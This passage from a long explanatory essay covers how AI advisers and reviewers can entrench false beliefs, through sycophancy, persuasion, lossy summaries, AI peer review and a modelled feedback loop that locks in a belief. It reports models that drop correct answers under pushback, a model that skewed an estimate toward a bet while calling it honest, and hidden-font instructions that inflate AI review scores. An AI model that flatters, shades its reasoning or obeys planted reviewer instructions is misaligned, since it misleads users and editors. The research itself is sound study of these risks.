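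People share this bias toward the status quo. In *Status Quo Bias Impedes Active Travel Policy* (2023), a large representative sample rated a town layout that favoured walking and cycling. Participants who read that the layout was only planned rated it lower than those who read that it was already in place. A chatbot may be no more biased than a typical voter, but one chatbot can give the same biased advice to every ministry that asks.

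Some caution about change is reasonable. Wynes himself thinks favouring the status quo might be very good for proven medical advice. The worst effects of an old policy have had time to appear, change costs money, and some changes are hard to reverse. The case for keeping an old arrangement is strongest when somebody has compared it with the alternative. Long use without a comparison is much weaker evidence, as decades of treating ulcers by reducing stomach acid showed.

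A user can check for the bias by asking the question both ways. Ines could ask whether beekeepers who have always fed syrup should stop, and then, in a new conversation, whether beekeepers who have never fed it should start. If the chatbot advises against both, she should ask what evidence it has apart from custom.

### Giving in and digging in

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users whether or not they are right. Training on human ratings encourages it, because people often give higher ratings to answers that agree with them. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, and attributed the flattery partly to training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

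Early chatbots already had this fault. In *Large Language Models are Echo Chambers*, Nehring, Gabryszak and colleagues (2024) gave five of them 333 opinions on subjects such as abortion and climate change. On average, the chatbots agreed about three times as often as they disagreed.

More recent models still abandon correct answers when users disagree. In the UNESCO tests, researchers disputed correct climate answers from 15 models, starting with simple disagreement and moving on to claimed expertise and fabricated evidence. Every model abandoned some correct answers. Das (2026) reports in *AI models abandon climate facts at the first sign of user push-back* that accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points under sustained pressure. About eight in ten of the changed answers changed at the first sign of disagreement, before the user had offered any evidence.

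*Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (Cheon, 2026) found nearly the opposite in three small open models. When simulated users expressed doubt while asking about climate change, vaccines or evolution, none of the models gave false balance, which means presenting a settled finding and its fringe rejection as similarly credible. On climate, one version of Meta's Llama used about three times as much language asserting the consensus when the user was strongly sceptical. A version of Qwen softened its tone but kept its position. A version of Mistral hardly changed its answers, and its internal activity did not clearly differ between sceptical and neutral users, so it may have kept its position only because it did not detect the doubt.

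Even the Llama model was not reliably firm. When users doubted vaccines, its rebuttals of vaccine myths weakened. As conversations about climate change grew more sceptical over five turns, it stated the facts less firmly but rebutted myths more firmly.

The UNESCO and Cheon results differ partly because the tests were different. The UNESCO researchers rejected answers that a model had already given and counted how many changed. Most of Cheon's users expressed doubt in the question itself, and Cheon mainly measured the wording of the replies, so a product could pass either test and fail the other.

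More importantly, neither test included a user who was right. Bayes's rule shows roughly how an adviser should respond to one. Suppose a chatbot is 90% confident that syrup helps, which is odds of 9 to 1. If Ines simply objects, its confidence should barely change. If she reports a result from nine hives that is twice as likely if syrup does not help as if it does, the odds fall to 9 to 2, or 82%. If the college then publishes a trial whose result is 100 times as likely if syrup does not help, the chatbot's confidence should drop to about 4%. A sycophantic adviser would drop to 4% when Ines first objected, while a dogmatic one would still be at 90% after the trial.

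A buyer can use one test to check whether a model ignores sound evidence and whether it gives in to mere disagreement. The buyer runs 100 conversations in which the user offers sound new evidence against the model's answer and 100 in which the user merely disagrees. The score is the number of answers the model changes in the first set minus the number it changes in the second. A model that changes 70 answers for evidence and 5 for mere disagreement scores 65, while one that changes 80 and 75 scores 5. A model that never changes its answer scores 0, though it would get the top mark on a test that measured only firmness.

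The chatbot can't inspect Ines's hives, and some users will invent results. It can still tell her how much her figures would matter if accurate, and who could check them.

### Conversations that change minds

Advisers can also change what users believe. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against those reasons for three rounds. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the drop lasted at least two months. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and rated 99.2% of them true.

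Studies on climate change have found smaller effects. Scimex's *Can ChatGPT turn a climate change sceptic around?* reports Australian research in which conversations with ChatGPT changed sceptics' views only slightly and inconsistently, and the effect tended to fade. In *Countering climate misinformation with large language models*, Wang (2026) had American adults use ChatGPT to assess climate claims. Their credibility ratings for the claims and the answers depended mainly on the person, and those who already accepted the scientific consensus gave higher ratings. People who reject the consensus may therefore be less inclined to believe a correction from ChatGPT.

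Conversations with AI can also strengthen belief in conspiracy theories. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues recruited 2,724 Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory and instructed GPT-4o to argue either for or against it. With its safeguards removed, the model raised belief about as much as it lowered it, and the standard version did almost the same. A later corrective conversation reversed the increase in belief. Telling the model to use only accurate information made it much less effective at promoting the theories.

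In a 2025 study in *Science* with about 77,000 British participants and 19 models, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues found that the methods that made models more persuasive about politics also tended to make their claims less accurate.

Instructing an AI adviser to use only accurate information helps, but it helps much less when experts share society's mistake. In 1975 a chatbot could have talked a patient out of the idea that bacteria cause ulcers by truthfully saying that acid-reducing operations worked and that Palmer's large study had found no bacteria. Most people who doubt expert opinion are wrong, so a persuasive adviser will usually make their beliefs more accurate. But it will also talk some correct doubters out of their doubts before anyone else hears them. Developers should therefore have advisers explain the evidence without giving them the goal of changing the user's mind, except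 perhaps where a mistaken belief could quickly kill someone.

### Summaries and group statements

Officials increasingly read AI summaries of what the public has sent them. As of 2024, at least seven US federal agencies used AI tools to analyse public comments, according to *How Large Language Models Systematically Misrepresent American Climate Opinions* (2025). In that study, models predicted the climate opinions of different groups of Americans. The models understated the differences between groups, making less concerned groups look more concerned than they were and more concerned groups look less concerned. This is only indirect evidence about summaries, because the models predicted opinions rather than summarising real comments.

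There is more direct evidence that summaries lose detail. Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee (2025) compared AI and human summaries of scientific papers and found the AI ones nearly five times as likely to contain broad generalisations. A minority finding is often a detail that such a summary drops, such as a side effect that appeared only in young men.

AI summaries of public comments can leave out rare reports. Suppose 5,000 people comment on a vaccine rule and 15 of them report the same bowel problem in babies. A summary of the ten most common themes will omit those 15. If the software reads only a random sample of 200 comments, it has about a 55% chance of missing all 15. An agency can avoid this by asking the software for a second list, of rare comments that report something checkable, with a link to each original. It can test the software by planting a few such comments and counting how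 many appear on the list.

AI can also help a group write a joint statement. In 2024, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind described one such system, the Habermas Machine, in *Science*. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age. A language model drafts several group statements, another model predicts how each member would rank them, and a voting procedure picks a winner. The members criticise the winning draft, and the system revises it. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards. The revised statements took account of dissenters' criticisms but kept to the majority's position.

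That is a good result for disputes about values, but a statement that nearly everyone can endorse is a poor way to convey a claim that hardly anyone believes. The beekeepers might end up agreeing that feeding is wise, that some members have concerns, and that the association should keep the matter under review. Ines would recognise her concern in that statement, but it would leave out her nine hives. The system also doesn't check facts, so a false belief shared by the whole group would end up in the statement.

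In 2023, Sara Fish and colleagues proposed generative social choice, which produces several statements instead of one. With n people and k statements, it aims to give any group of at least n/k people who share a view a statement that represents them reasonably well. If 101 beekeepers get five statements, a view needs about 21 supporters to qualify, so the method protects sizeable minorities but not a group as small as the two doctors in Perth. Whichever method an organisation uses, it should let any member attach a short dissent with evidence, and the software should not be able to merge that dissent into anything else.

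### Three ways to answer Ines

| Design | What Ines would read | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| One calibrated answer | "Feed them. There is about a 90% chance that syrup improves winter survival." | Hides the reasons and the untested alternative |
| A range of defensible answers | "The handbook recommends feeding every hive. Some keepers feed only light hives, and a few feed none." | False balance |
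| An answer with its best objection | "Feed them (about 90% confidence). The best objection is that nobody has compared fed and unfed hives. A trial with 60 in each group could change this answer." | A weak or invented objection |

An adviser is calibrated if about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right. Calibration helps people who need to act quickly, and it is much better than false certainty. But developers check calibration against accepted answers, so they would mark the advice to feed syrup as correct every time until the college published its trial.

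Readers who see only a number also cannot tell what influenced it. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate the number of spots on all living giraffes, and mentioned a bet that would send money to a good or a bad cause depending on the answer. In one run, where an estimate below 40 million would have helped the good cause, Claude Opus 4.6 started at 54 million and worked down to 36 million. Its reasoning summary repeatedly described the estimate as honest. Such biases were often small, and the task was artificial. Still, a reader could dispute the figure of 300 spots per giraffe behind the answer only if the model showed it.

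*On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* argues that a model can narrow people's access to knowledge, even when its answers are correct, if it always gives the same explanation where several are valid. It finds that leading models often do this. Offering users a range of answers addresses this problem and may also earn the trust of people who distrust official sources. PsyPost's *News chatbots that present multiple viewpoints tend to earn the trust* reports such an effect among people who believe conspiracy theories, though people can also trust a source that misleads them.

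Presenting several views risks false balance. If 85% of bee specialists favour feeding and three other views have 5% each, the Hill-Shannon formula gives 1.8 effective opinions, but an answer with four equal paragraphs makes it look like four. Using the same format for whether the measles vaccine causes autism would do real harm. Scientific American's *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Has Started Reciting Climate Denial Talking Points* describes a version of xAI's chatbot that promoted fringe climate views. Grok's reply to a reporter who asked why cited efforts to make it "politically neutral". Chatbots' explanations of their own training are unreliable, but an instruction to be neutral could easily have that effect. An adviser that presents a range of views should therefore show how much support each has, and a range suits questions about values better than questions of fact.

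When a question of fact has a live alternative answer, the best design is usually to give one answer along with the strongest objection to it. This gives Ines clear advice for this October and tells her what the advice depends on. The objection has to be real, though. *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2026) describes how models asked to speak as a member of some group often produce a caricature. A chatbot with web access can avoid this by finding a real dissenter's argument and linking to it. It also needs to be able to report that it found no serious objection, or it will invent objections to settled facts, such as those about measles.

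Developers then need a rule for deciding which alternatives are live. They can't rely on expert agreement alone, because then no challenge to a mistake shared by experts would qualify. A better rule is that an alternative is live if some recorded observation supports it and nobody has run a fair direct test of it. The idea that bacteria cause ulcers would have qualified in 1975, since Freedberg and Barron had published their observations and nobody had run a controlled trial of antibiotics. The idea that vaccines cause autism would fail, because researchers have tested it many times. The idea that singing to bees helps them through the winter would also fail, unless someone had reported that it did. The rule will sometimes miss an alternative because the record is in another language or a government has suppressed it. A later section deals with models that refuse to criticise governments.

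Telling users what would change the answer can also help produce that evidence. Suppose 1,000 beekeepers ask the chatbot about syrup, and 2% of them agree to leave half of their ten hives unfed, chosen at random. That gives 100 fed and 100 unfed hives, enough to detect the difference between 70% and 90% survival. If the handbook is right and feeding raises survival by that much, the experiment will lose about 20 more colonies than if every hive had been fed, while the other 980 beekeepers will have followed the best available advice.

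Somebody has to collect those counts. If Ines mentions a doubt only to a chatbot, it stays in a private conversation, whereas an entomologist might see it on a forum. The chatbot's answer should therefore say where she can send her result, such as the college for a beehive or the drug-safety office for a side effect.

Wynes suggests that people ask chatbots to make the case for doing something new, but users who have never doubted a belief won't think to ask for the objection to it. They would miss all this if developers offered it only on request. One sentence of objection in the standard answer would reach them too, and anyone who just wants to know what to do in October can stop reading after "Feed them."

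## Using AI in peer review and research without screening out challenges

The entomologist who read Ines's post needs money for the trial and, later, a journal to publish the result. Both usually depend on peer review, in which other specialists judge a proposal or paper before a funder or editor decides. Societies rely on science more than on any other institution to correct factual errors, so a reviewer who rejects a correct challenge can do more harm than a feed that ranks it low. Funders and journals now have to decide how much reviewing AI should do.

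### Human reviewers and new ideas

Human reviewers tend to mark down very new ideas. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) ran a real grant competition at an American medical school. They randomly assigned 15 of the 150 proposals to each of 142 researchers and hid everyone's names. Scores rose with novelty up to a point, then fell. Reviewers were also harsher on proposals close to their own specialty, probably because they noticed more faults. This lowered scores by up to 1.1 points out of ten, and the novelty penalty was about as large. Boudreau and colleagues could not rule out that the most novel proposals really were worse on average.

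Kyle Siler and colleagues followed 1,008 articles submitted to three leading medical journals, as Physics Today's *Journal rejection doesn't imply lack of article importance* describes. The journals accepted 62, and 757 of the rest were later published elsewhere. The accepted articles got more citations on average, but the journals had rejected all 14 of the most-cited articles, 12 of them without sending them to reviewers. Missing all 14 could be chance, because an editor picking 62 of the 819 published articles at random would do so about a third of the time. The citation averages suggest that the editors could recognise solid work, but there is no sign that they could recognise exceptional work.

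Peer review did better at one smaller journal, which publishes social simulation research. *Assessing peer review by gauging the fate of rejected manuscripts* finds that papers the journal rejected and that were later published elsewhere averaged about 14 citations, compared with 34 for the papers it accepted. Neither study covers the papers that outsiders never write because a famous scientist dominates the subfield.

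Human reviewers also disagree a great deal. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (Zhu, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) reports that when the machine-learning conference NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, one committee rejected about 57% of the papers the other accepted. An AI reviewer therefore doesn't have to be very good to match human reviewers, but it could easily make their bias against new ideas more uniform.

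### How far AI has entered peer review

ICLR, another machine-learning conference, received about 7,000 papers in 2024 and nearly 20,000 for 2026. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (Lee, 2026) reports that Pangram Labs, which makes AI-detection software, flagged 21% of the 75,800 reviews for the 2026 conference as entirely AI-generated. That is about 16,000 reviews, though detection errors mean the true number could be higher or lower. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) cites a *Nature* survey which found that more than half of researchers already use AI tools when they review, often against the rules.

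Some conferences have officially introduced AI into peer review. In a randomised trial at ICLR 2025, a model offered reviewers comments on about 20,000 reviews. Zhu and colleagues report that 27% of the reviewers updated their reviews, which became about 80 words longer and more informative. ICML let some reviewers use approved models in 2026. AAAI ran a pilot in which models wrote reviews (*How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review*, 2026). The ICLR design is the safest of these because a person still wrote the review and chose the score.

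### What tests of AI reviewers have found

AI reviewers raise many of the same points as human reviewers. In an early test, GPT-4's comments overlapped with a human reviewer's by 31% on papers from *Nature* journals and 39% on ICLR papers, about as much as two human reviewers' comments overlap.

Their scores are less reliable. Li and colleagues had 12 models review 898 papers from NeurIPS and ICLR. Most models gave higher scores than people did, and Meta's Llama-3.3-70B scored papers 1.5 to 2.4 points out of ten too high. GPT-5.4, however, scored ICLR papers about half a point lower than people did. Inflation therefore depends on the model, and a buyer can test for it and adjust.

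Scores that bunch together are harder to correct for. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) had 26 models propose hypotheses based on the research questions in recent papers, then asked the papers' authors to rate the hypotheses. The 5,259 scientists who gave usable answers scored weak ideas low. AI judges rated nearly everything in the upper middle of the scale, and the correlation between their ratings and the scientists' never exceeded 0.35 (1 would be a perfect correlation). Telling the judges to use extreme scores barely helped.

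AI judges also seem to rate AI work more highly. In the same study, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave AI hypotheses 6.67 out of nine for novelty and the authors' own 4.36, though the scientists' ratings did not support such a gap. *LLM-REVal* (2025) found that AI reviewers scored AI-written papers above human papers on the same topic, while human reviewers did not. If many people used AI both to write and to review, a researcher who wrote without it would be at a disadvantage.

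Prestige affects AI reviewers as it does people. In *Prestige over merit*, Howell, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o-mini ten published papers under invented names from Harvard, Stanford or one of two little-known state universities. In every field they tested, the same paper got a lower quality score when it was attributed to a little-known university. The effect on recommendations to reject was smaller and less certain, and the model dates from 2024. Marshall was a trainee in Perth, so a reviewer with this bias would have given his work on the bacteria a lower score. Journals can hide authors' names, but that may not be enough, because GPT-4o-mini could identify who wrote six of the ten papers until the researchers altered the titles and abstracts.

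Zhu and colleagues found that people commented more on whether a study's design was new and clearly presented, while GPT-5-mini focused on rigour and technical details. This might help a dissenter with good data, because the model would comment less on whether the idea seemed odd. But Li and colleagues cite a finding that models are 4.5 times as likely as people to repeat limitations the authors have already disclosed. Researchers who disclose a small sample could therefore get a worse review than those who don't mention it.

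Authors can also manipulate AI reviewers. Li and colleagues used a special font to hide an instruction to give only a positive review. People saw ordinary text, but software that extracted the text read the instruction. This raised many low-scoring papers to a score good enough for acceptance, although some models were much less affected than others. Having the software read an image of the page should block this particular trick.

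### Nobody has tested challenges to a consensus

No published study seems to have tested whether AI reviewers mark a paper down because it contradicts an accepted view. Existing tests mostly compare AI scores with human ones, so an AI reviewer that copied human prejudices would do well on them.

Bao and colleagues found that scientists deciding whether to pursue an idea gave about two and a half times as much weight to how likely it seemed to be true as to how novel it was. The scientists also preferred ideas that resembled their own work. The researchers trained a model on these preferences, and it predicted scientists' judgements better than existing AI judges did. A funder that used such a model would get a more accurate picture of what experts favour, including their preference for familiar ideas.

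In *LLM-REVal*, AI reviewers kept giving low scores to human-written papers about limitations, such as risks and unfairness, even after several revisions, though human experts thought the papers were valuable. Bao and colleagues studied hypotheses that predict no effect where others expect one, such as "autumn syrup does not help bees". People proposed these in only 0.8% of papers, and every model proposed them much less often. When people had proposed one, none of the models did in 90.6% of cases. If a field relied on AI for its hypotheses, its researchers would rarely ask whether an accepted treatment works.

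Lee suggests that AI reviewers learn to expect success because journals mostly publish successes, but nobody has tested this either. In 1977 the psychologist Michael Mahoney sent 75 reviewers papers with identical methods but different results, and the reviewers rated the methods lower when the results contradicted their own views. A journal could cheaply run the same test on an AI reviewer, using two versions of a few hundred papers, one that supports the accepted view and one that contradicts it. The AI may reasonably require more evidence for a surprising result, but it should rate the methods the same in both versions.

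### Does AI narrow what scientists study?

Reviewers can only judge the research that scientists choose to do, and AI may affect that choice too. In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) analysed 41.3 million papers published between 1980 and 2025 in six natural sciences. They trained a language model to identify, from titles and abstracts, which papers used AI, and experts checked a sample of its decisions. The model identified about 311,000 such papers, or 0.75% of the total.

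Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, received 4.84 times as many citations, and led their first project 1.37 years sooner. To measure the range of topics, Hao and colleagues represented each paper as a point in a mathematical space where papers on similar subjects lie close together, then measured how widely samples of papers were spread. Samples of AI papers were spread 4.63% less widely than samples of other papers. Papers that built on the same AI paper cited one another 22% less often, which suggests that many people were working on similar problems without engaging with each other's work.

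Research that used AI was concentrated in areas with plentiful data, which may matter more for correction than the 4.63% figure. Warren started from a blue line that nobody had collected data on. If scientists advance their careers by analysing large existing data sets, fewer of them will look for something that no data set contains.

The narrowing result has drawn several reasonable objections. A Google DeepMind employee, commenting on the blog Programmable Mutter, pointed out that the method selects papers with a shared technical vocabulary, which would place them closer together whatever they were about. AI may also suit only some topics, in which case it did not cause the difference. Another commenter objected that the definition of AI includes statistical methods that are decades old. Papers that cite AI papers cover 3.46% more ground than those that cite other papers, so AI research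 may be producing tools that many fields can use. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully establish cause and effect. Their 4.63% figure is the difference between AI papers and other papers. Because AI papers make up only 0.75% of the total, it does not mean that science as a whole has narrowed by that much.

Other studies have found mixed results. *When AI Meets Science* (Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas, 2026) classified 227 million works by a different method and also found that AI-based research was concentrated in fewer topics. This research was cited more and, in most fields, retracted more often. But *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) studied AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins. After its release, basic research on proteins whose structures had been unknown rose by 15–40% relative to research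 on those whose structures were already known. AlphaFold supplied missing information, whereas most AI tools analyse existing data.

The narrowing effect may also change as models improve. Bao and colleagues found that older chat models proposed very similar hypotheses, while models that reason before answering proposed hypotheses as varied as those of human authors. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes economic models in which moderately capable AI draws scientists towards safe, incremental work and only very capable AI draws them towards new questions. The evidence for narrowing is strong enough to justify continued funding for new instruments and data, but too weak to justify discouraging the use of AI.

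### AI checks for errors in published papers

AI can also find mistakes that human reviewers missed. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), Federico Bianchi and colleagues used GPT-5 to look for objective errors, such as wrong formulas and miscalculations, in published AI papers. Human experts examined 316 of the reported errors and confirmed 263, so about one in six was a false alarm. Other tools have done worse. *Nature* reported in 2025 that the research-integrity specialist Nick Brown looked at 40 papers flagged by a service called YesNoError and found 14 false alarms.

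False alarms matter because a person has to examine every report. Suppose a journal runs a checker over 10,000 old papers and gets five reports for each, and one in six reports is wrong. At 15 minutes a report, staff would need 12,500 hours to go through all 50,000, and about 8,000 would be false alarms. The journal should start with errors that would change a paper's conclusion, and let the authors reply before it publishes anything.

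These checks mostly find places where a paper contradicts itself or basic mathematics, and they don't find assumptions that a whole field shares. Palmer's 1954 study of stomach samples could have passed them. But Palmer had cited the paper that warned about his stain, so a tool that compared a study's methods with the warnings in its references might well have caught the problem. Building that tool seems more useful than building another search for arithmetic slips.

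### The exponent of matrix multiplication

In November 2026 AI overturned an expectation that many mathematicians and computer scientists had shared for decades about how fast matrices can be multiplied. A matrix is a table of numbers, and the obvious way to multiply two matrices with n rows and n columns takes about n³ steps. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that takes about n^2.81. By 2024 researchers had reduced the exponent to about 2.371, and many expected the true minimum to be 2. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes an AI-generated proof, released by OpenAI, that the minimum is exactly 9/4. For very large matrices, doubling the number of rows and columns therefore multiplies the work by about 4.8, rather than the expected 4.

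OpenAI published the first half of the proof on 2 October, arguing that an exponent of 9/4 is achievable. The November paper supplied the second half, proving that no method can do better. Several mathematicians soon found their own proofs of the first half. By 27 October Amir Shpilka had published *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4*, which explains the argument and gives an explicit algorithm.

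The proof of the exponent result also has a version for Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed logical rules. Another program, Comparator, checks that the proof establishes exactly the stated theorem and uses only Lean's three standard axioms. A sceptic can therefore read a short statement of the theorem and run the check without following all 111 pages of the paper. Lean's rules are the same however surprising the theorem is and whoever wrote the proof.

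People still have to judge whether the formal statement means what they think it means. The Lean version covers methods that only add, subtract and multiply, while the paper also allows division. This difference matters little because Strassen showed in 1973 that, over infinite number systems, division does not change the exponent. Computer checking also matters because AI makes mistakes in mathematics. In October, OpenAI withdrew three papers in algebraic geometry after a sign error was found, and none of them had a computer-checked version.

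A challenger who has a checkable proof does not need an editor like Munro to keep looking for a willing reviewer, or a laboratory like Skirrow's to repeat the work, so the third and fourth steps of correction can take only days.

### Why most fields have no such check

Everything needed to judge a proof about matrices is in its text. Testing whether syrup helps bees requires feeding some hives, leaving others unfed and waiting until March. Even then, a critic can object that the unfed hives stood in a sunnier field. No program, including a better AI reviewer, can settle that objection from the text of the paper.

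Other fields can still borrow part of the method. Researchers can publish their data and code so that a program can repeat the analysis, and they can agree with reviewers beforehand on what result would count against the accepted view. Some journals do this through registered reports, in which reviewers judge a study's plan before anyone knows the outcome, and the journal promises to publish either way. Lee cites a comparison in psychology in which 96% of ordinary papers reported positive results, compared with 44% of registered reports. Researchers may choose this format for riskier ideas, which would explain some of the gap. But the format does give them a way to publish unwelcome results, and it prevents reviewers, human or AI, from marking down the methods because they dislike the result.

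### Designing review that lets challenges through

AI should check things that have a definite answer, such as whether the totals add up, whether the data are available, and whether an earlier paper reported the same effect. Editors should not let it reject papers before a person has seen them. Automating that first screening would save a busy journal the most time, but the medical journals rejected 12 of their 14 most-cited submissions at that stage.

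If a journal uses several AI reviewers, it should choose models that make different mistakes. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) proposes drawing reviewers from different operators and, where possible, different model families, and recording each judgement before the reviewers see one another's. Törnberg calls for experiments to test these proposals, but recording judgements this way is worth adopting anyway because it takes almost no extra work. Human reviewers should also write down their scores before they read any AI review, and the journal should measure the panel's effective number of judgements.

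Törnberg also suggests separating two decisions that journals usually combine: whether the evidence supports a claim, and how much attention the claim deserves. Journals would then publish a sound trial of autumn syrup even if every reviewer thought the question trivial, and readers could find it later.

Funders should reserve some money for proposals that divide their reviewers. Averaging the scores makes a proposal look mediocre if one expert loves it and two dislike it. AI scores can make this worse because they bunch together. In this invented example, a funder adds three AI scores of 6 to three human scores for each proposal.

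| Proposal | Human scores | Average | Spread | Average with AI | Spread with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 6, 6, 6 | 6.0 | 0 | 6.0 | 0 |
| Disputed | 9, 4, 2 | 5.0 | 2.9 | 5.5 | 2.1 |
| Weak | 3, 3, 3 | 3.0 | 0 | 4.5 | 1.5 |

*The spread is the standard deviation, which measures how far scores typically lie from their average.*

The disputed proposal stands out clearly from the weak one when only human scores are counted. Adding the AI scores makes the two look much more alike, and part of the weak proposal's apparent disagreement is then just the difference between human and AI scores. The funder should therefore measure disagreement from the human scores alone.

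Much disagreement among reviewers is noise, so a wide spread in their scores should not be enough to win a grant. Under a reasonable rule, a proposal would qualify only if at least one human reviewer gave it a high score with written reasons and no reviewer found a fatal flaw in its method. The funder could then draw lots among the proposals that qualify. *Demanding peer review is associated with higher impact in published science* (2026) offers some indirect support. It finds that published papers that went through tougher reviews tended to have more impact later, though it leaves out papers that never passed review. Nobody seems to have tested a reserve of this kind, so a funder might start by setting aside five grants in every hundred and compare their results with the rest after several years.

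Authors also need a way to appeal to a person who has not seen the AI's review and can send the paper to a new reviewer. Many will not appeal, so a journal should also pick some rejected papers at random for a fresh human review. The most important ground for appeal is that the review's only objection was that the paper contradicts what everyone knows. Clinicians raised that objection when they told Warren the stomach was sterile, and a model trained on their textbooks would probably have done the same.

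## Feedback between models and users that can fix a false belief in place

Language models learn from what people write and from how people rate their answers, while people learn from what the models tell them. If each side treats the other as an independent source, both can grow more confident without any new evidence.

Suppose a beekeeper is 75% sure that feeding his bees syrup in autumn helps them, or odds of 3 to 1. He mentions this to a chatbot, and the developer trains the next version on conversations like his, so it also gives odds of 3 to 1. If he treats that as an independent opinion, he will use Bayes's rule to multiply the two, which gives 9 to 1, or 90%. Repeating the cycle once more gives 81 to 1, or about 99%, without any new evidence about the syrup.

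There is good evidence for each half of this loop. Developers train on people's ratings, and the experiments on conspiracy theories showed that chatbots can change beliefs. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) cites a study in which writers who got ideas from a language model produced stories that were more creative individually but more similar to one another. There is much less evidence about the whole loop, in which people's increasingly similar output trains the systems that made it similar, and *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) describes it as unstudied.

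### A mathematical model of lock-in

The closest attempt to study the whole loop is by Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*. Their model has N participants, one chatbot and N − 1 users, who all try to estimate the same unknown number. For the beekeepers, it might be how many more hives in every hundred survive the winter if they get syrup. Each round has three steps:

1. Each participant takes a new measurement, which is right on average but noisy. The average of a participant's own measurements is their private belief, and its precision (one divided by its variance) grows with every measurement.
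2. The chatbot sees each user's overall belief, and each user sees the chatbot's. Users do not talk to each other, and nobody sees anyone else's private belief.
3. Each participant combines their private belief with what they have just seen, giving more weight to more precise beliefs. The result is their new overall belief, which others see in the next round.

The trust matrix is a table of how much each participant trusts each of the others. A value of 0 means ignoring the other's belief, 1 means accepting its stated precision, and 0.1 means treating it as a tenth as precise as stated. The chatbot's trust in every user is λ₁, which represents how strongly developers train it on users' views, and every user's trust in the chatbot is λ₂.

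The double counting happens in step three, when the chatbot and each user add the other's belief as if it were new, even though each belief already includes what the other said earlier. The chatbot adds λ₁ times the precision of each of N − 1 users' beliefs, and each user then adds λ₂ times the total, so each round trip multiplies the repeated precision by (N − 1)λ₁λ₂. Qiu and colleagues prove that beliefs converge on the truth if this product is 1 or less. If it is greater than 1, the repeated precision grows exponentially while the precision from real evidence grows only steadily, and beliefs become fixed on something other than the truth.

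With N = 101, a small difference in trust is enough to cross the threshold.

| | Both trust values 0.09 | Both trust values 0.11 |
|---|---|---|
| (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ | 0.81 | 1.21 |
| Outcome | Converges on the truth | Locks in |
| Measurements the group has made after 100 rounds | 10,100 | 10,100 |
| Measurements that would justify a user's confidence | About 520 | About 830,000 |
| Initial weight users give a new trial worth 10,000 measurements | 95% | 1% |

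*The last three rows follow from the model's equations if all measurements are equally noisy and the chatbot also takes one each round.*

In the locked-in group, the new trial's weight would never exceed about 7%, even if every participant accepted its result as their own evidence.

The proof shows that a locked-in belief will almost certainly be wrong by some amount, but not by how much. In this example, the users would be far too confident in their estimate, but it would be very nearly right. The measurement errors are random and independent, so they largely cancel out in the early rounds, and the final error would typically be about 3% of the error in a single measurement.

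The outcome is much worse if the early evidence contains a shared mistake. Suppose every measurement in the first 20 rounds is off by the same amount because everyone learned the same faulty way of counting survivors. At trust values of 0.11, the group would keep about 85% of that error forever, even if every later measurement were sound. At 0.09, only about 2% of it would remain after 1,000 rounds. The loop is therefore more dangerous for preserving old mistakes than for creating new ones.

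### A simulation with 100 agents

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop with beliefs stated in ordinary language. GPT-4.1-Nano, a small OpenAI model, played 100 people and an authority they consulted. The topics were four opinions from the Change My View forum, including the view that population decline is good for future generations. In each round, the authority saw the group's beliefs and announced its own, and then each simulated person restated their belief in fewer than ten words. Another model rated each statement on a scale from 0 to 1 between two extreme positions.

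The groups converged on all four topics, ending near 0.1 or 0.9. The agents began divided on whether people should remember the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg as a failure for not retiring, with an average near 0.5. After 200 rounds, they were tightly clustered around 0.9. Eight runs gave similar results.

The instructions partly explain this result. They described the authority to the agents as an expert, although it knew only what the agents believed. They also required the authority to choose one of the existing beliefs and forbade the agents to call the issue complex. No new evidence entered the simulation, and the same small model played every role. The simulation shows that a loop like this can eliminate disagreement, but it can't show that the group settled on something false, because most of the topics were matters of judgement.

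### What happened in real ChatGPT conversations

Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models through a free website over about a year. They removed 97,809 conversations that looked automated. A language model then listed the concepts in each conversation, and software arranged about 5.4 million of them in a tree, with specific concepts at the tips and broader groups towards the root. The main analysis used the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion, which the researchers call value-laden.

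Their measure, lineage diversity, depends on how far up the tree two concepts meet. "Honey" and "beeswax" would probably meet in a small group, while "honey" and "abortion" might meet only at the root. If the tree has T concepts and the smallest group containing both members of a random pair has G, then

D = 1 − log(average of T/G) / log T.

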